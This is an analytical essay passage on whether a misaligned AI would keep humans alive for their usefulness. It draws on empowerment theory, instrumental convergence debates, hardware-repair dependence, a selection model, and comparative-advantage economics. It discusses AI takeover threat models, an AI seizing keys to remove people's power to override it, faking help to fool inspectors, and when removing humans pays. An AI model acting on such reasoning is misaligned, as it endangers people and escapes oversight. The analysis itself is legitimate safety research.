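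The companion's protection is not instrumental, because the designer put the player's options into its objective. It will defend even a player who has never done anything for it. A companion that maximised only its own empowerment would run unless the player's survival later brought it more than 1 extra bit. The two companions might look equally loyal to a player who was good at opening chests, but the second would abandon a player who was no help at all.

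Designers who put human empowerment into an AI's objective still have to decide whose empowerment counts. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) tested assistants in small grid worlds with more than one person. An assistant that maximised one person's empowerment could significantly reduce another person's influence and rewards. Maximising both people's empowerment jointly reduced this problem, but the assistant's own user then received less reward. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes adding up the long-term power of many people in a way that penalises inequality and risk. The AI would favour actions that score highly on this total without always taking the top one. Under such an objective, a person's options count whether or not that person is useful to the AI, so the protection would not end if the AI found a substitute for them.

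### The helper and the jailer

Suppose an AI values people only for how they affect its own options, and it controls a robot in a small building where nothing happens by chance. On its own it can reach 2 states, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. With a helper who opens doors when asked, it can reach 5 states, or log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. With an opponent who locks it in, it can reach only 1 state, or 0 bits. The helper and the opponent could be the same person, with the same keys and the same knowledge of the building.

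The AI may have to decide whether to keep this person around before it knows how they will behave. If they help with probability p and otherwise lock the AI in, keeping them gives 2.32p bits on average, compared with 1 bit alone, so they are worth keeping if p is above about 43%. The threshold is slightly higher for POWER. By the n/(n + 1) rule from earlier, the AI's POWER is ⅔ alone, ⅚ with a helper and ½ with a jailer. The helper adds as much as the jailer takes away, so p has to be above 50%.

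Both calculations leave out the possibility that the AI takes the keys. If its robot can work the locks, it can reach all 5 states whatever the person does, so the person adds no options. It might also let the person out only when it needs a door opened. People's ability to override a system would count against them, just as the jailer's lock does.

Some helpers are also hard to rank. Suppose this one opens three doors but has to close one of the AI's two original routes to do so. The AI can now reach four states instead of two, which doubles its empowerment. But if the only thing it wanted was down the closed route, it is worse off. This is a simple example of Tarsney's point that options cannot always be ranked by the power they bring.

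Even a helper who removes none of the AI's options is useful only for some goals. If each of the 5 states is equally likely to be the one the AI wants most, there is a 2 in 5 chance that the AI could reach that state without help. POWER and empowerment describe how useful someone would be across many goals or outcomes, but any actual AI will have particular goals.

### From useful options to behaviour

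Several philosophers have challenged the inference from "this would help with most goals" to "this is what AI systems will do". They were mainly disputing predictions that AI will seize power, but the hypothesis that AI will protect useful humans depends on the same inference, so their objections weaken it too.

Thorstad's distinction between what would help an agent, what it will pursue, and how far it will go also applies to protecting humans. Technicians might help with nearly any project, but it does not follow that a system will try to keep them safe. Or it might replace a smoke detector to protect them, but not abandon a profitable project that was slowly poisoning the town. So someone who uses Thorstad's distinction to dismiss the danger of takeover needs a further argument about what the system will pursue, and how strongly, before relying on human usefulness for safety.

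He also objects to counting shuffled reward functions. He imagines valuing helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but he does not think he came anywhere near having the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more shuffled versions of him that favour crime, but it does not make him any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, most arrangements of car parts would not drive, yet nearly every new car does. An AI's behaviour depends on how its goals came about, which the count leaves out. The same objection applies when the shuffled versions are ones in which technicians are useful.

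Thorstad's Dreamland example shows how much depends on what counts as a separate state. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland. One could accept this, which would mean there is an easy way to make AI safe. Or one could say that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but in that case the number of states was a poor guide to begin with. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer. A helper's measured value can be inflated in the same way. If the helper in the small building unlocked a corridor of 1,000 numbered but otherwise identical broom cupboards, the AI's empowerment would rise from 1 bit to nearly 10, although the helper would still be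 no use to it.

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this, noting that some shuffled versions may be likelier than others in practice and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They argued that someone with no information about an agent's goals should expect power-seeking where the conditions of the theorems hold, and that even a careful designer may find it hard to specify a reward function that avoids it. This is a reasonable defence of a warning, but it gives less support to the hope that an AI system would protect humans. If we know nothing about a powerful system's goals, the idea that it will probably find us useful is a poor basis for trusting it.

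In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent, Sia, whose desires are random. How much she likes each possible world is drawn independently, and is as likely to be above the average as below it. For any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. Biases appear only when she has more than two options or the choice has several stages. She is then biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that leave her more choices later. Gallow finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the biases support Bostrom's fears weakly at best.

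The third bias is the one that could protect a helper. Suppose Sia must choose between a wing of the building where a helper gives her access to 5 end states and another wing where she can reach 2 others alone. If all 7 are equally likely to be her favourite, she chooses the helper's wing with probability 5/7, or about 71%. In the other 29% of cases, she has no use for the helper.

The bias against chance, however, counts against protecting humans. The expected value of a gamble is an average of good and bad outcomes, so a gamble is seldom the best option on a long list. People are hard to predict, so a future that depends on their decisions is more of a gamble than one in which they are absent or locked up. But Gallow argues, as Thorstad reports, that disempowering humans could also close off options, because it might leave an agent with fewer others to interact with. Both considerations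 are real, and we can't tell which is larger just by assuming that an agent's desires are chosen at random.

Critics of Gallow reply that desires are never random in this way, since agents usually value similar worlds similarly. A system that wants steel bridges will prefer nearly any world with more steel to one with less, so resources are far more reliably useful to it than to Sia. That restores much of the case for expecting AI systems to seek resources. Whether it also restores the case for expecting a system to protect people depends on what the system wants. It might value engineers in most of the worlds it considers if it wants to build bridges, but it would value them in none if it wants silence.

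*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and argues that neither of the main kinds, one based on probability and the other on fit, supports the dangerous conclusion. On a probabilistic account, an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved than it would be on some baseline, so whether an act promotes a goal can depend on the baseline chosen. Rescuing the technicians makes the data-centre project more likely to finish if the alternative is that nobody repairs the pumps. But if a robot crew would otherwise start work the same afternoon, rescuing the technicians may not promote the goal at all.

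Finally, some critics think the discussion assumes an agent that cannot exist, one that adds everything up into a single score and maximises it. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that realistic decisions involve too many interacting variables for any physical computer to evaluate a complete utility function. He follows the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who held that achieving a goal means keeping many variables within acceptable limits. Heylighen concludes that instrumental values cannot converge, and that today's language models have no goals of their own in any case.

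If he is right, AI systems have less reason to take over, but also less reason to protect anyone. A system that only kept its temperatures and backlog within limits would have no motive to seize the power grid while both were normal. It would also have no motive to look into the bad wiring in the technicians' dormitory until someone missed work and the backlog grew. If a system had no goals of its own, humans could not be useful to it.

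Defenders of instrumental convergence reply that an agent does not need a complete utility function. A chess program cannot evaluate every line of play, but it still protects its queen, and it sacrifices the queen when it calculates that doing so wins. They add that developers are trying to build systems that can plan and carry out long projects, which requires fairly stable aims. Whether a system has reason to seize power or to protect useful humans then depends partly on how long its project lasts. A system with five minutes to fetch a coffee gains nothing from a year-long plan to take over the world, or from protecting a technician whose next repair is months away. A system with a ten-year project could have reason to do either.

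## Dependence on human repair and maintenance

A system with a ten-year project will need new hardware long before it finishes. For now, people make, ship and fit the parts, so the system has a reason to keep those people alive. Neyer, who had supported data-centre hardware at Google, built a second essay around this reason, *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI* (2022). He wrote it for a prize competition about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks. The competition's estimate was a 15% chance that, if somebody built AGI by 2070, people would lose control of it and go extinct or lose most of their future. Neyer argued for 5%. He didn't believe anyone could work out how to give an AI the right goals, so he thought people's only real chance was that it would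 find them useful or find it safer to keep them.

### Why killing people would endanger the system

Neyer's starting point was that computers break all the time. He thought most adults, including most who work in technology, badly underestimate this because they never see the constant repairs. Processors, memory chips, fans, pumps and power supplies wear out, and the replacements come from factories all over the world. An AI that suddenly killed everyone would destroy the economy that makes its spare parts, and its hardware would then fail part by part.

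An AI system could try to replace people with robots first, but Neyer doubted that this would be worth the risk when a working supply chain already exists. In the discussion below his first essay, he wrote that getting a robot to re-seat an optical cable reliably had turned out to be very hard. A person can do this on about 90 watts of power and can also debug a neural network.

Richard Ngo had replied to that essay that this was a good argument against suddenly killing humans but not against gradually automating them away. He expected automation to happen by default, because people are cheap now but won't always be the cheapest option. It would also remove people from decisions, which would suit an AI whose goals conflicted with theirs. Neyer welcomed the distinction and said the question was now what gradual replacement would look like. In the second essay he suggested that it might take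 a hundred years and consist of improving human biology until people were partly machines, which he thought would be a good outcome. One reader asked why the AI would replace people with better people instead of with robots that have no feelings and do what it wants. The argument from repair gives no reason to expect better people, because a system that needs its pumps fixed has reason to want good repairers whether or not they resemble humans.

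Donald Hobson disputed the claim that people need few resources. People eat plants, and he estimated that photosynthesis is about a tenth as efficient as solar panels, even for a diet of only potatoes. By that estimate, the land that feeds one 90-watt person could supply about 900 watts of electricity, so a robot that used 500 watts would need less land than a person. People also take years to train, whereas a welding robot can start work as soon as it receives its instructions. They need shielding from radiation and many chemicals, and they make trouble if treated badly. Hobson added that the first robots could be ten times slower than people, as long as they were reliable and could build better ones.

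Neyer and Hobson are mostly talking about different periods. Neyer is describing an AI that still buys its processors, while Hobson is describing one close to the limits of technology. Hobson wrote that an AI would quickly remedy its reliance on human-made chips, but he didn't show how long this would take. Neyer is right until the AI no longer relies on those chips, even if that takes forty years.

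Another reader thought that an AI could do without people before it had a replacement for them. It could leave many of its drives switched off as spares and keep more than three copies of its data. Fans, capacitors and spinning disks usually fail before the silicon chips, which are the hardest parts to make. If a drive has a 5% chance of failing each year, it has about a 40% chance of failing within ten years. A system that keeps three copies on separate drives and never replaces a drive would then have about a 6% chance of losing all three in that time. With ten copies, the chance would be about 1 in 9,000.

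A system could also make its hardware last longer by doing less. *Machines that know they are aging* (2026) proposes software that monitors its hardware's decline and adapts gradually by switching to smaller models, planning less far ahead, and prioritizing tasks that achieve the most for the resources they use.

The calculation about drives assumes that they fail independently. If the power station stops, all ten copies go offline together, and adding more wouldn't help. Spares also run out, so they are enough only if robots can take over repairs and manufacturing before then. The reader who proposed spares expected robots to take over quickly, but allowed that robotics research might be hard for an AI that didn't already have robots.

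### How far AI is from self-sufficiency

Self-sufficient AI systems could maintain and expand their own hardware and energy supply without human help. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed this as a milestone in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026. Her test is whether AI systems could keep making copies of themselves if every human suddenly died. To keep running, they would have to maintain the power supply, the buildings and their own robots. To grow, they would have to mine very pure quartz, make it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations.

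Under this definition, intelligence alone does not make an AI self-sufficient. If people still ran the power stations, an AI capable of running them might lose power before it could build and deploy robots to replace those people. Cotra wrote that AI systems clearly lacked the necessary abilities at the time. She thought they might become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

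*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* gives estimates from Cotra and Lee that differ by decades. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, puts the chance of AI self-sufficiency within 20 years below 10%. His median is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. He bases this partly on his reporting on robots. Six years earlier, he had watched delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and written that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere, even though Lee knows of no major technical breakthrough they needed.

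Lee is more doubtful about robots' bodies than about their intelligence. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. A human body can work for decades and heal from cuts, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. Cotra thinks the main obstacle is that robots lack the intelligence to use the bodies they have, and that obstacle could disappear much sooner. She also mentions a route without humanoid robots, in which very capable AI systems direct laboratory work that produces tiny self-replicating machines.

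Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know things such as which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on such knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could also read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

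Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates that a shortage of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints, currently caps the output of humanoid robots at about 500,000 a year, some 30 times what factories make now. At that rate, the fleet would level off at 2.5 million robots if each lasted five years, but at only 500,000 if each lasted one year. Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. Robots needn't replace them one for one, since fixed machines already do much of the work, but robots that wear out in a year would make replacing them harder.

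*Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* sets out Kokotajlo's view that superintelligent AI could create a robot economy within months by converting car factories, as governments did in wartime. Epoch AI found that a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries. Converting an existing factory could be quicker, but it would still need suppliers for parts such as gearboxes.

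Software is advancing faster than the automation of physical repair. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that AI agents couldn't yet operate on their own for long, because they lost track of longer tasks and often failed to adapt to obstacles. Part of that judgement soon became outdated. Lo and Zhao mention that later that year, about 700 agents in an OpenAI evaluation took part in breaking into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. But agents with these hacking skills still can't do physical maintenance, such as replacing a data centre's fans.

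### When people stop being worth keeping for their work

A system stops needing people in stages. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra separates three milestones for any sector of the economy. At adequacy, machines can just barely produce something without people. At parity, removing the machines would slow the sector more than removing the people. At supremacy, removing the people would increase output, as it already does in chess, where a human partner makes the computer play worse. Farming has not reached even adequacy. Tractors and harvesters have multiplied what a farmer can produce, but they would sit idle without people.

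A system interested only in output would have reason to keep people until supremacy. Adequacy also matters, because from then on the system could kill everyone without causing its own end. According to The Sociable, the think tank RAND listed the ability to survive without human maintainers among four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replied that an AI which had already taken control would not need to hurry, since it would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

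Suppose that people and machines together produce 100 units a year, and that machines alone would produce 10 a year for twenty years before catching up. Removing the people would then lose 1,800 units. A system that planned a million years ahead would expect about 100 million units, so it should accept that loss to avoid even a 1 in 55,000 chance of people ruining the project. But if the machines had a 1% chance of breaking down for good during those twenty years, the system should keep the people unless they were more than 1% likely to ruin the project. It could also wait until its robots were better. A system that plans this far ahead therefore has only a weak reason to spare people for their output over the next few decades, but it also has good reason not to rush to replace them.

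Dependence on people in general may also give little protection to any particular person. Cotra asked Lee about a world in which AI systems supply all the expertise and tell people what to do through earpieces. Lee thought this would be possible a decade or more before robots could replace people, but would still take tens of millions of workers. The AI systems would need people for physical work, but they could replace any one worker with almost anybody else, so they would have no more reason to protect a chip engineer than a stranger who could follow instructions.

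### An automated data centre as a warning sign

Neyer proposed watching for a fully automated data centre that doesn't rely on a working global supply chain. In the earlier discussion he had described a sealed building whose machines repair everything inside it and need nothing from outside except discarded consumer electronics. He thought the world was far from having one.

His proposal combines two different achievements: running a data centre without staff and making its parts without people. Robots could swap the fans in a data centre with no staff, but if the new fans come from a factory full of people, the AI still depends on people. A building that could turn old phones into working processors would contain a small chip industry, and an AI able to build one would probably have stopped needing most people already. AI systems might also become self-sufficient without such a building,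 through mines, factories and power stations that depend on each other but not on people. A sealed data centre would therefore be good evidence that people had lost this protection, but the absence of one would be only weak evidence that they still had it.

Neyer also suggested measuring how often data centres, optical networks and power plants need human intervention. That is more practical but could mislead, because the frequency of intervention shows how long a system could last without people, not whether it could last indefinitely. Suppose a site needs a technician every day, and robots reduce this to once every hundred days. Interventions have fallen by 99%, but if the technicians died, the site would still stop after about a hundred days. Lee expects much automation to look like this, with specialised robots doing 95 to 99% of a job and a person doing the rest.

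Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain of AI production, count the people it can't run without, and track that number over time. This would be far more work than watching for one building, but it would measure the dependence directly. Lee would pay most attention to how many humanoid robots there are, what they cost and how easy they are to repair, because those are the robots that could do the last 1%.

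### Lo and Zhao's model of selection

Neyer imagined a single AI working out what it needs. Lo and Zhao instead model how selection acts on competing systems, none of which has to reason about people. Helpful systems can spread because people are more likely to get them running again after a failure.

The unit of the model is an instance, meaning enough computing power to run one copy of some standard AI model. Instances that share an inherited way of behaving, such as the copies of one company's model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes between three months and a year. In each generation, an instance either uses all its earnings to get more instances of its lineage running or gives up a fraction c of them to provide a service that benefits people. Lo and Zhao call the second behaviour aligned, regardless of what the instance wants. The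 share of a lineage's instances that behave this way is f.

In a normal cycle, a selfish instance has m successors and a helpful one has m(1 − c), where c is the fraction lost by helping. But instances of one lineage run on the same weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) and often on the same infrastructure, so they can fail together. Such a shock occurs with probability p in each cycle. After a shock, people restore a helpful instance with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s. At s = 1 they restore only helpful instances, and at s = ½ they restore both kinds equally often. Each restored instance has hH successors, and every instance, restored or not, also has hA successors through the lineage's own ability to repair itself.

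The lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth. Logarithms are the right measure because growth multiplies from cycle to cycle. A lineage that doubles forty-nine times and then shrinks to nothing has nothing, however good its average looked. If people target perfectly and AI can't repair itself, the quantity to maximise is

p log(f × hH) + (1 − p) log(m(1 − cf))

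The first part is growth in a shock, when only the helpful share comes back. The second is growth in a normal cycle, when each helpful instance slightly slows the lineage's growth. Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − cf), which simplifies to f = p/c. The best lineage is a mixture, with enough helpful instances to recover from a shock and enough selfish ones to grow quickly between shocks. This works only if the instances act independently. If they all did the same thing in a given cycle, a mixture would give no protection, and the best lineage would either always help or never help, except in a tie.

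With imperfect targeting and some self-repair, the formula becomes

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r

where r = 2s − 1, and f is 0 or 1 if the formula gives a number outside that range. The value of r is the difference between a helpful instance's chance of restoration and a selfish one's. The term p/c is the value of helping as insurance, which is higher if shocks are common and help is cheap. The middle term is the loss from mistaken restorations, since a selfish instance that people restore anyway has the insurance without paying for it. The last term is the loss from self-repair, because a lineage that can restore itself has less need of insurance. Both losses are divided by r because poor targeting makes each helpful act earn less.

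Suppose that a shock comes in one cycle out of fifty (p = 0.02) and that helping costs 5% of earnings (c = 0.05).

| Targeting accuracy (s) | Self-repair relative to human repair (hA/hH) | Insurance | Loss from mistakes | Loss from self-repair | Helpful share (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 20% | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
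| 90% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

In the last row, people still restore the right instances nine times out of ten and do most of the repair work, but selection favours hardly any help. With these values of p and c, help disappears once self-repair reaches about 41% of human capacity, however accurately people target repairs. It also disappears if targeting accuracy is below about 78%, even if AI can't repair itself. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Because p and c are both amounts per cycle, the results also depend on how long a cycle is.

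### Why need alone does not produce help

If people restore instances at random (s = ½), selection favours AI systems that give people no help, even if every AI system would perish without people. Suppose two companies run rival lineages on the same power grid, and one lineage spends 5% of its earnings on keeping the grid's engineers healthy. Both lineages get reliable electricity, but the one that funds the engineers' care grows 5% less than its rival in every normal cycle, so its share of the hardware shrinks.

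Neyer's argument faces a serious difficulty in a world with many competing AI systems, because each would prefer that another one protected the engineers. A single AI that ran everything would get the whole benefit of protecting them, so it might well do so. Competitors might agree to share the work, as firms sometimes do, but instances in Lo and Zhao's model can't make agreements.

People can change the result most easily by rewarding helpful systems while everything is working, for example with more data, hardware or money. If the expected extra reward makes up for what a system loses by helping, selection favours helping whether or not there are shocks. If helping lowers an instance's normal earnings by 5% and people tell helpful systems from unhelpful ones with 90% accuracy, a reward worth 6.25% of those earnings would be enough. In this model, a modest regular reward works better than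 rescue after a disaster that comes once in fifty cycles.

### How the incentive can wear away

Suppose again that people offer only repairs. A lineage could put some of its earnings into repairing itself instead of helping people. Selection favours whichever gives more recovery per unit spent, so a small improvement in self-repair can cause a sudden switch. If each restored instance has one successor (hH = 1) and people target repairs with 90% accuracy, giving up 5% of earnings to help people brings an extra 0.8 successors in a shock, or 16 per unit of earnings. Self-repair that brings 15 per unit is not worth the investment, but if better robots raise that to 17, selection favours lineages that stop helping people altogether and invest in robots.

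The incentive can also disappear without better robots, just because there are more AI systems to maintain. Suppose people can do only a fixed amount of restoration, and each instance's self-repair equals 20% of the repair people can give it. If the number of instances doubles, each gets half as much human repair, so self-repair now equals 40% of it. With perfect targeting, the helpful share falls from 0.20 to less than 0.01. If AI can keep growing without people, AI help for people eventually disappears for good. If it can't, the AI population can't grow without limit, but help may or may not return. In one simulation, help returned whenever shocks shrank the AI population enough to make human repair plentiful again for the remaining instances.

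People might also stop targeting. Checking how AI systems behave and withholding repairs from the selfish ones takes effort, while everyone may enjoy the benefits. In the model, people who target have children who target. If the benefits are shared equally, they have fewer descendants than people who don't target, and they gradually die out. Targeting can last if those who do it keep enough of the benefit, but only once enough people take part. With p and c as before and no self-repair, selection favours any help from AI only if more than 55% of people target perfectly while the rest choose at random.

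The model is least convincing here as a description of people, because they don't inherit a policy on restarting computers, and they can hire inspectors, pass laws and copy what works within a few years. But the free-rider problem doesn't depend on inheritance. If a company's cheapest AI supplier treats outsiders badly, the company still has a strong incentive to restart the system and leave the boycott to others.

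### When some help is too little

Even if selection favours some help, people could still die out. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity raises human population growth, that selfish activity lowers it, and that both effects increase as the ratio of AI to people rises. If selfish activity does as much harm per unit as helpful activity does good, and AI's influence can grow without limit, people need at least half of AI activity to be helpful. If selfish activity does half as much harm, they need at least one third. The helpful share of 0.20 that results from perfect targeting with 20% self-repair is too small in both cases. With that share, people die out in the model if AI can also outgrow the human population without human repair.

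If AI can't repair itself at all, each shock destroys more of the AI population as the human population shrinks, until too little AI is left to do much harm and people recover. This dependence protects people even though it doesn't make AI any more helpful. In one simulation, both populations rose and fell in this way.

When self-repair is possible and human repair capacity grows with the human population, the outcome depends heavily on luck. Lo and Zhao ran two simulations from the same starting point. In one, five shocks during the first human generation held AI back long enough for the human population to grow, which made human repair more valuable and AI more helpful. The other had only one shock, so AI grew faster and the human population declined towards zero. Across 1,000 random sequences of shocks, the share of AI that was helpful reached a safe level within ten human generations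 in 52% of cases.

People could also try to force AI systems to help by limiting the spread of those they judge to be selfish. Lo and Zhao give an example in which helping reduces growth by 10%, faking help reduces it by 15%, escaping human control reduces it by 20%, and inspectors make a mistake one time in ten. Honest help is the most successful strategy only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a selfish instance's successors. A smaller penalty favours selfishness, while a larger one favours faking because inspectors sometimes punish honest systems by mistake but never catch the fakers. If the controls later ended and people restored instances at random, a lineage that always helped, reducing its growth by 5% each cycle, would shrink relative to a selfish one to about 8% of its former size over fifty cycles, roughly one human generation.

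Selection in the model can also be very slow. Most of the results assume that AI behaviour has already settled at the share that selection favours. In Lo and Zhao's simulations, the adjustment after human controls ended typically took 600 to 2,200 cycles, or 12 to 45 human generations. AI developers, who decide which systems to build and keep, could produce a much faster change, and so could a system that plans.

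## Trade and taxation

An AI system that can repair its own hardware might still want people around if their work frees it for more valuable tasks. This is economists' standard argument from comparative advantage, and people who expect AI to leave humans in peace often rely on it. The argument gives a reason to trade with someone weaker, but it assumes that the stronger party won't seize the weaker one's land.

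### A worker who is worse at everything

A party has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less of other output to make it than another party would, even if the other party is better at making everything. The English economist David Ricardo explained this in 1817 using trade in cloth and wine between England and Portugal. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 chips or do 100 repairs, while a human can make 1 chip or do 5 repairs. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up one chip for each repair it does, while the human gives up only a fifth of a chip. The human therefore has the comparative advantage in repairs.

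If the human spends an hour doing 5 repairs, the AI saves three minutes, in which it can make 5 chips. The AI gains as long as it pays the human less than 5 chips. The human could have made 1 chip alone in that hour, so gains from any wage above 1 chip. At a wage of 3 chips, each is 2 chips better off. These gains stay the same if the AI becomes ten times faster at both jobs, because the human's 5 repairs still save it enough time to make 5 chips.

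Suppose the land and energy that sustain the human for that hour would yield the AI 10 chips if it used them itself. Removing the human would then gain the AI 10 chips an hour. Trading would gain it at most 4, because the trade yields 5 chips and the human would accept no wage below 1. Even if the human worked for nothing, the AI would gain only 5. If removing the human took a large one-time outlay of resources, that would protect the human only for a time, as it did the data-centre technicians.

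Ricardo's arithmetic correctly shows that both parties do at least as well by trading as by being left alone. It doesn't compare trading with conquest, because it assumes that each party survives and keeps its own labour and land.

Even an AI that respected property might not pay a human enough to live on. In the example, the land and energy needed to keep a human alive for an hour cost 10 chips, because the AI would pay up to that much for them, but the highest possible hourly wage is 5. A human who owns enough land can live on part of it and rent out the rest, but one who owns nothing can't afford to eat, even though nobody has broken a law. Comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but it doesn't guarantee that the job pays enough to buy food.

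The example also treats the AI's time as fixed. If the AI could run an extra copy of itself for 20 chips an hour, it could get 5 repairs done for 1 chip. The human could make at least that much alone, so there would be no gain from trade. Supervision can also eliminate the gain. If the AI spends three minutes explaining and checking the repairs, it uses up all the time it saved.

Copying can't stay that easy forever, though. If a copy takes 20 chips an hour to run and makes 100, the system should keep adding copies until it runs short of energy, land or hardware. Its time then becomes scarce again, and human help becomes worth paying for. But people use land and energy that are now scarce too, so the same shortage gives the system more to gain by removing humans.

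### Sunlight and horses

Some people who expect superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) to be harmless argue that the solar system has so much energy elsewhere that such a system would have no use for the Earth. Their critics reply that a system building solar collectors all around the Sun would lose a little energy, about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, if it left a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. A system that aims to collect as much energy as possible, and has no interest in what lives on the Earth, has no reason to give up even that. If it cared about people slightly, the small size of the loss would matter a great deal, but people would then survive because of its concern for them, not because they were useful to it.

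To buy the sunlight, people would have to offer something that is worth more to the system than the energy and that it couldn't get more cheaply elsewhere. If robots and solar panels on a field could produce more of what the system wants than the farmers there could, no price for the sunlight would suit both sides.

Critics most often cite the horse as a precedent. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 20 million in the early 1910s to about 4.5 million in 1959, as cars, lorries and tractors took over their work. A horse could still pull a cart, but its work was often worth less than the cost of its hay and stable, and owners sent many horses to slaughter.

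Defenders of Ricardo answer that horses never traded with anyone. Their owners decided what work they did and whether they lived, and a horse couldn't refuse and live on its own. This defends the theorem well but offers people little comfort, because humans under a much stronger system might be in the horse's position rather than Portugal's. The number of American horses later recovered to more than 6 million, largely because people who no longer needed their work were still fond of them and enjoyed riding them.

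European colonists both traded with Native Americans and took their land, though critics also cite them as an example of taking land instead of trading. The trade was large, especially in furs and deerskins, and Massachusetts at times accepted wampum, beads made from shells, as legal money. Trade didn't prevent seizure, since colonists needed Native Americans' trapping skills to get furs but could farm the land without them.

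### What ants could sell

A common objection to the idea that AI might trade with people is that people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), in a post for the research group AI Impacts, asked why we don't. She broadly rejects the usual explanation, which is that ants have nothing we want and are too weak to stop us taking it if they did. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue to cracks, or watch for smoke inside walls. Nobody can take these services by force, since killing a colony yields only some dirt and a few crumbs.

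Ants would also be cheap compared with a human cleaner, who costs around $35 an hour. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kg of food a day. That much sugar costs around $3, so she allows $5 to tempt the ants away from foraging. She calculates from how long meat ants take to strip a small carcass that a colony can move about 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria.

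According to Grace, we don't hire ants because we can't communicate with them. We can't tell them what we want or what we would give them in return, and they may lack the concepts and memory to keep a bargain. Even a simple message would help. If ants could understand that leaving the house would get them a plate of honey in the garden, we could keep the kitchen clean without killing them. AI systems can already talk to people, so this obstacle wouldn't stop them from trading with us.

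Grace's critics doubt that language is all the ants lack. An ant that could talk still couldn't carry out an unfamiliar order or recognise what a spy should look for. Ants would also be valuable mainly because people can't build reliable machines of that size, whereas a very capable AI could probably build machines to do whatever human hands do. Grace concedes much of this. She expects AI systems eventually to have less use for people than we would have for ants that could talk, but she says this need not happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so people might keep many small uses for a while. Being able to communicate lets people and AI systems benefit from each other's abilities, but it doesn't stop an AI system from learning to do everything itself.

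Grace points out that people with no useful skills could still offer to get out of the way. Suppose a system wants a valley, and driving the villagers out would cost it 50 while paying them to leave would cost 20. Both sides do better with the payment than with force, although the villagers lose their valley either way and will get a worse offer once force is cheaper. Paying for good behaviour every year is less attractive. If mosquitoes could agree to stop biting in return for stored blood, and the blood cost 20 a year while exterminating them cost 50 once, feeding them would be cheaper for the first two years, but extermination would be cheaper from the third year on.

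### The computing cost of a person

An AI with plenty to do has an opportunity cost, because any hour it spends on one task is unavailable for others. In the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin connect this point to the ants and suggest that a paper by the economist Pascual Restrepo could be read as a formal version of it.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy that has AGI, which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with computing power, or compute. This includes physical work, which computers do by controlling machines. For each kind of work, a finite amount of compute can replicate what a person does in an hour. That amount may be enormous for work such as therapy, where machines might need a lot of compute to make up for the lack of a human touch. The total stock of compute is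 limited at any moment but grows without end.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can keep growing only if there is more of that work or its price rises without limit. Producing energy and growing food are likely examples. He calls other work supplementary because the economy can grow without more of it. Crafts and hospitality may be examples. He proves that machines eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work, though people may keep doing some of it alongside them.

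This seems to contradict Ricardo's theory of trade, which suggests that machines and people would specialise. Suppose machines made all the chips and people did all the repairs. As compute grew, the number of chips would rise every year but the number of repairs would stay the same, until unrepaired equipment held up production. Machines would then have to do repairs as well. Restrepo points out that even in Ricardo's theory, only one of two countries has to specialise fully. If the other is large enough, it makes both goods, and its costs set the prices.

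In the simple case where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

Y = v × (Q + H)

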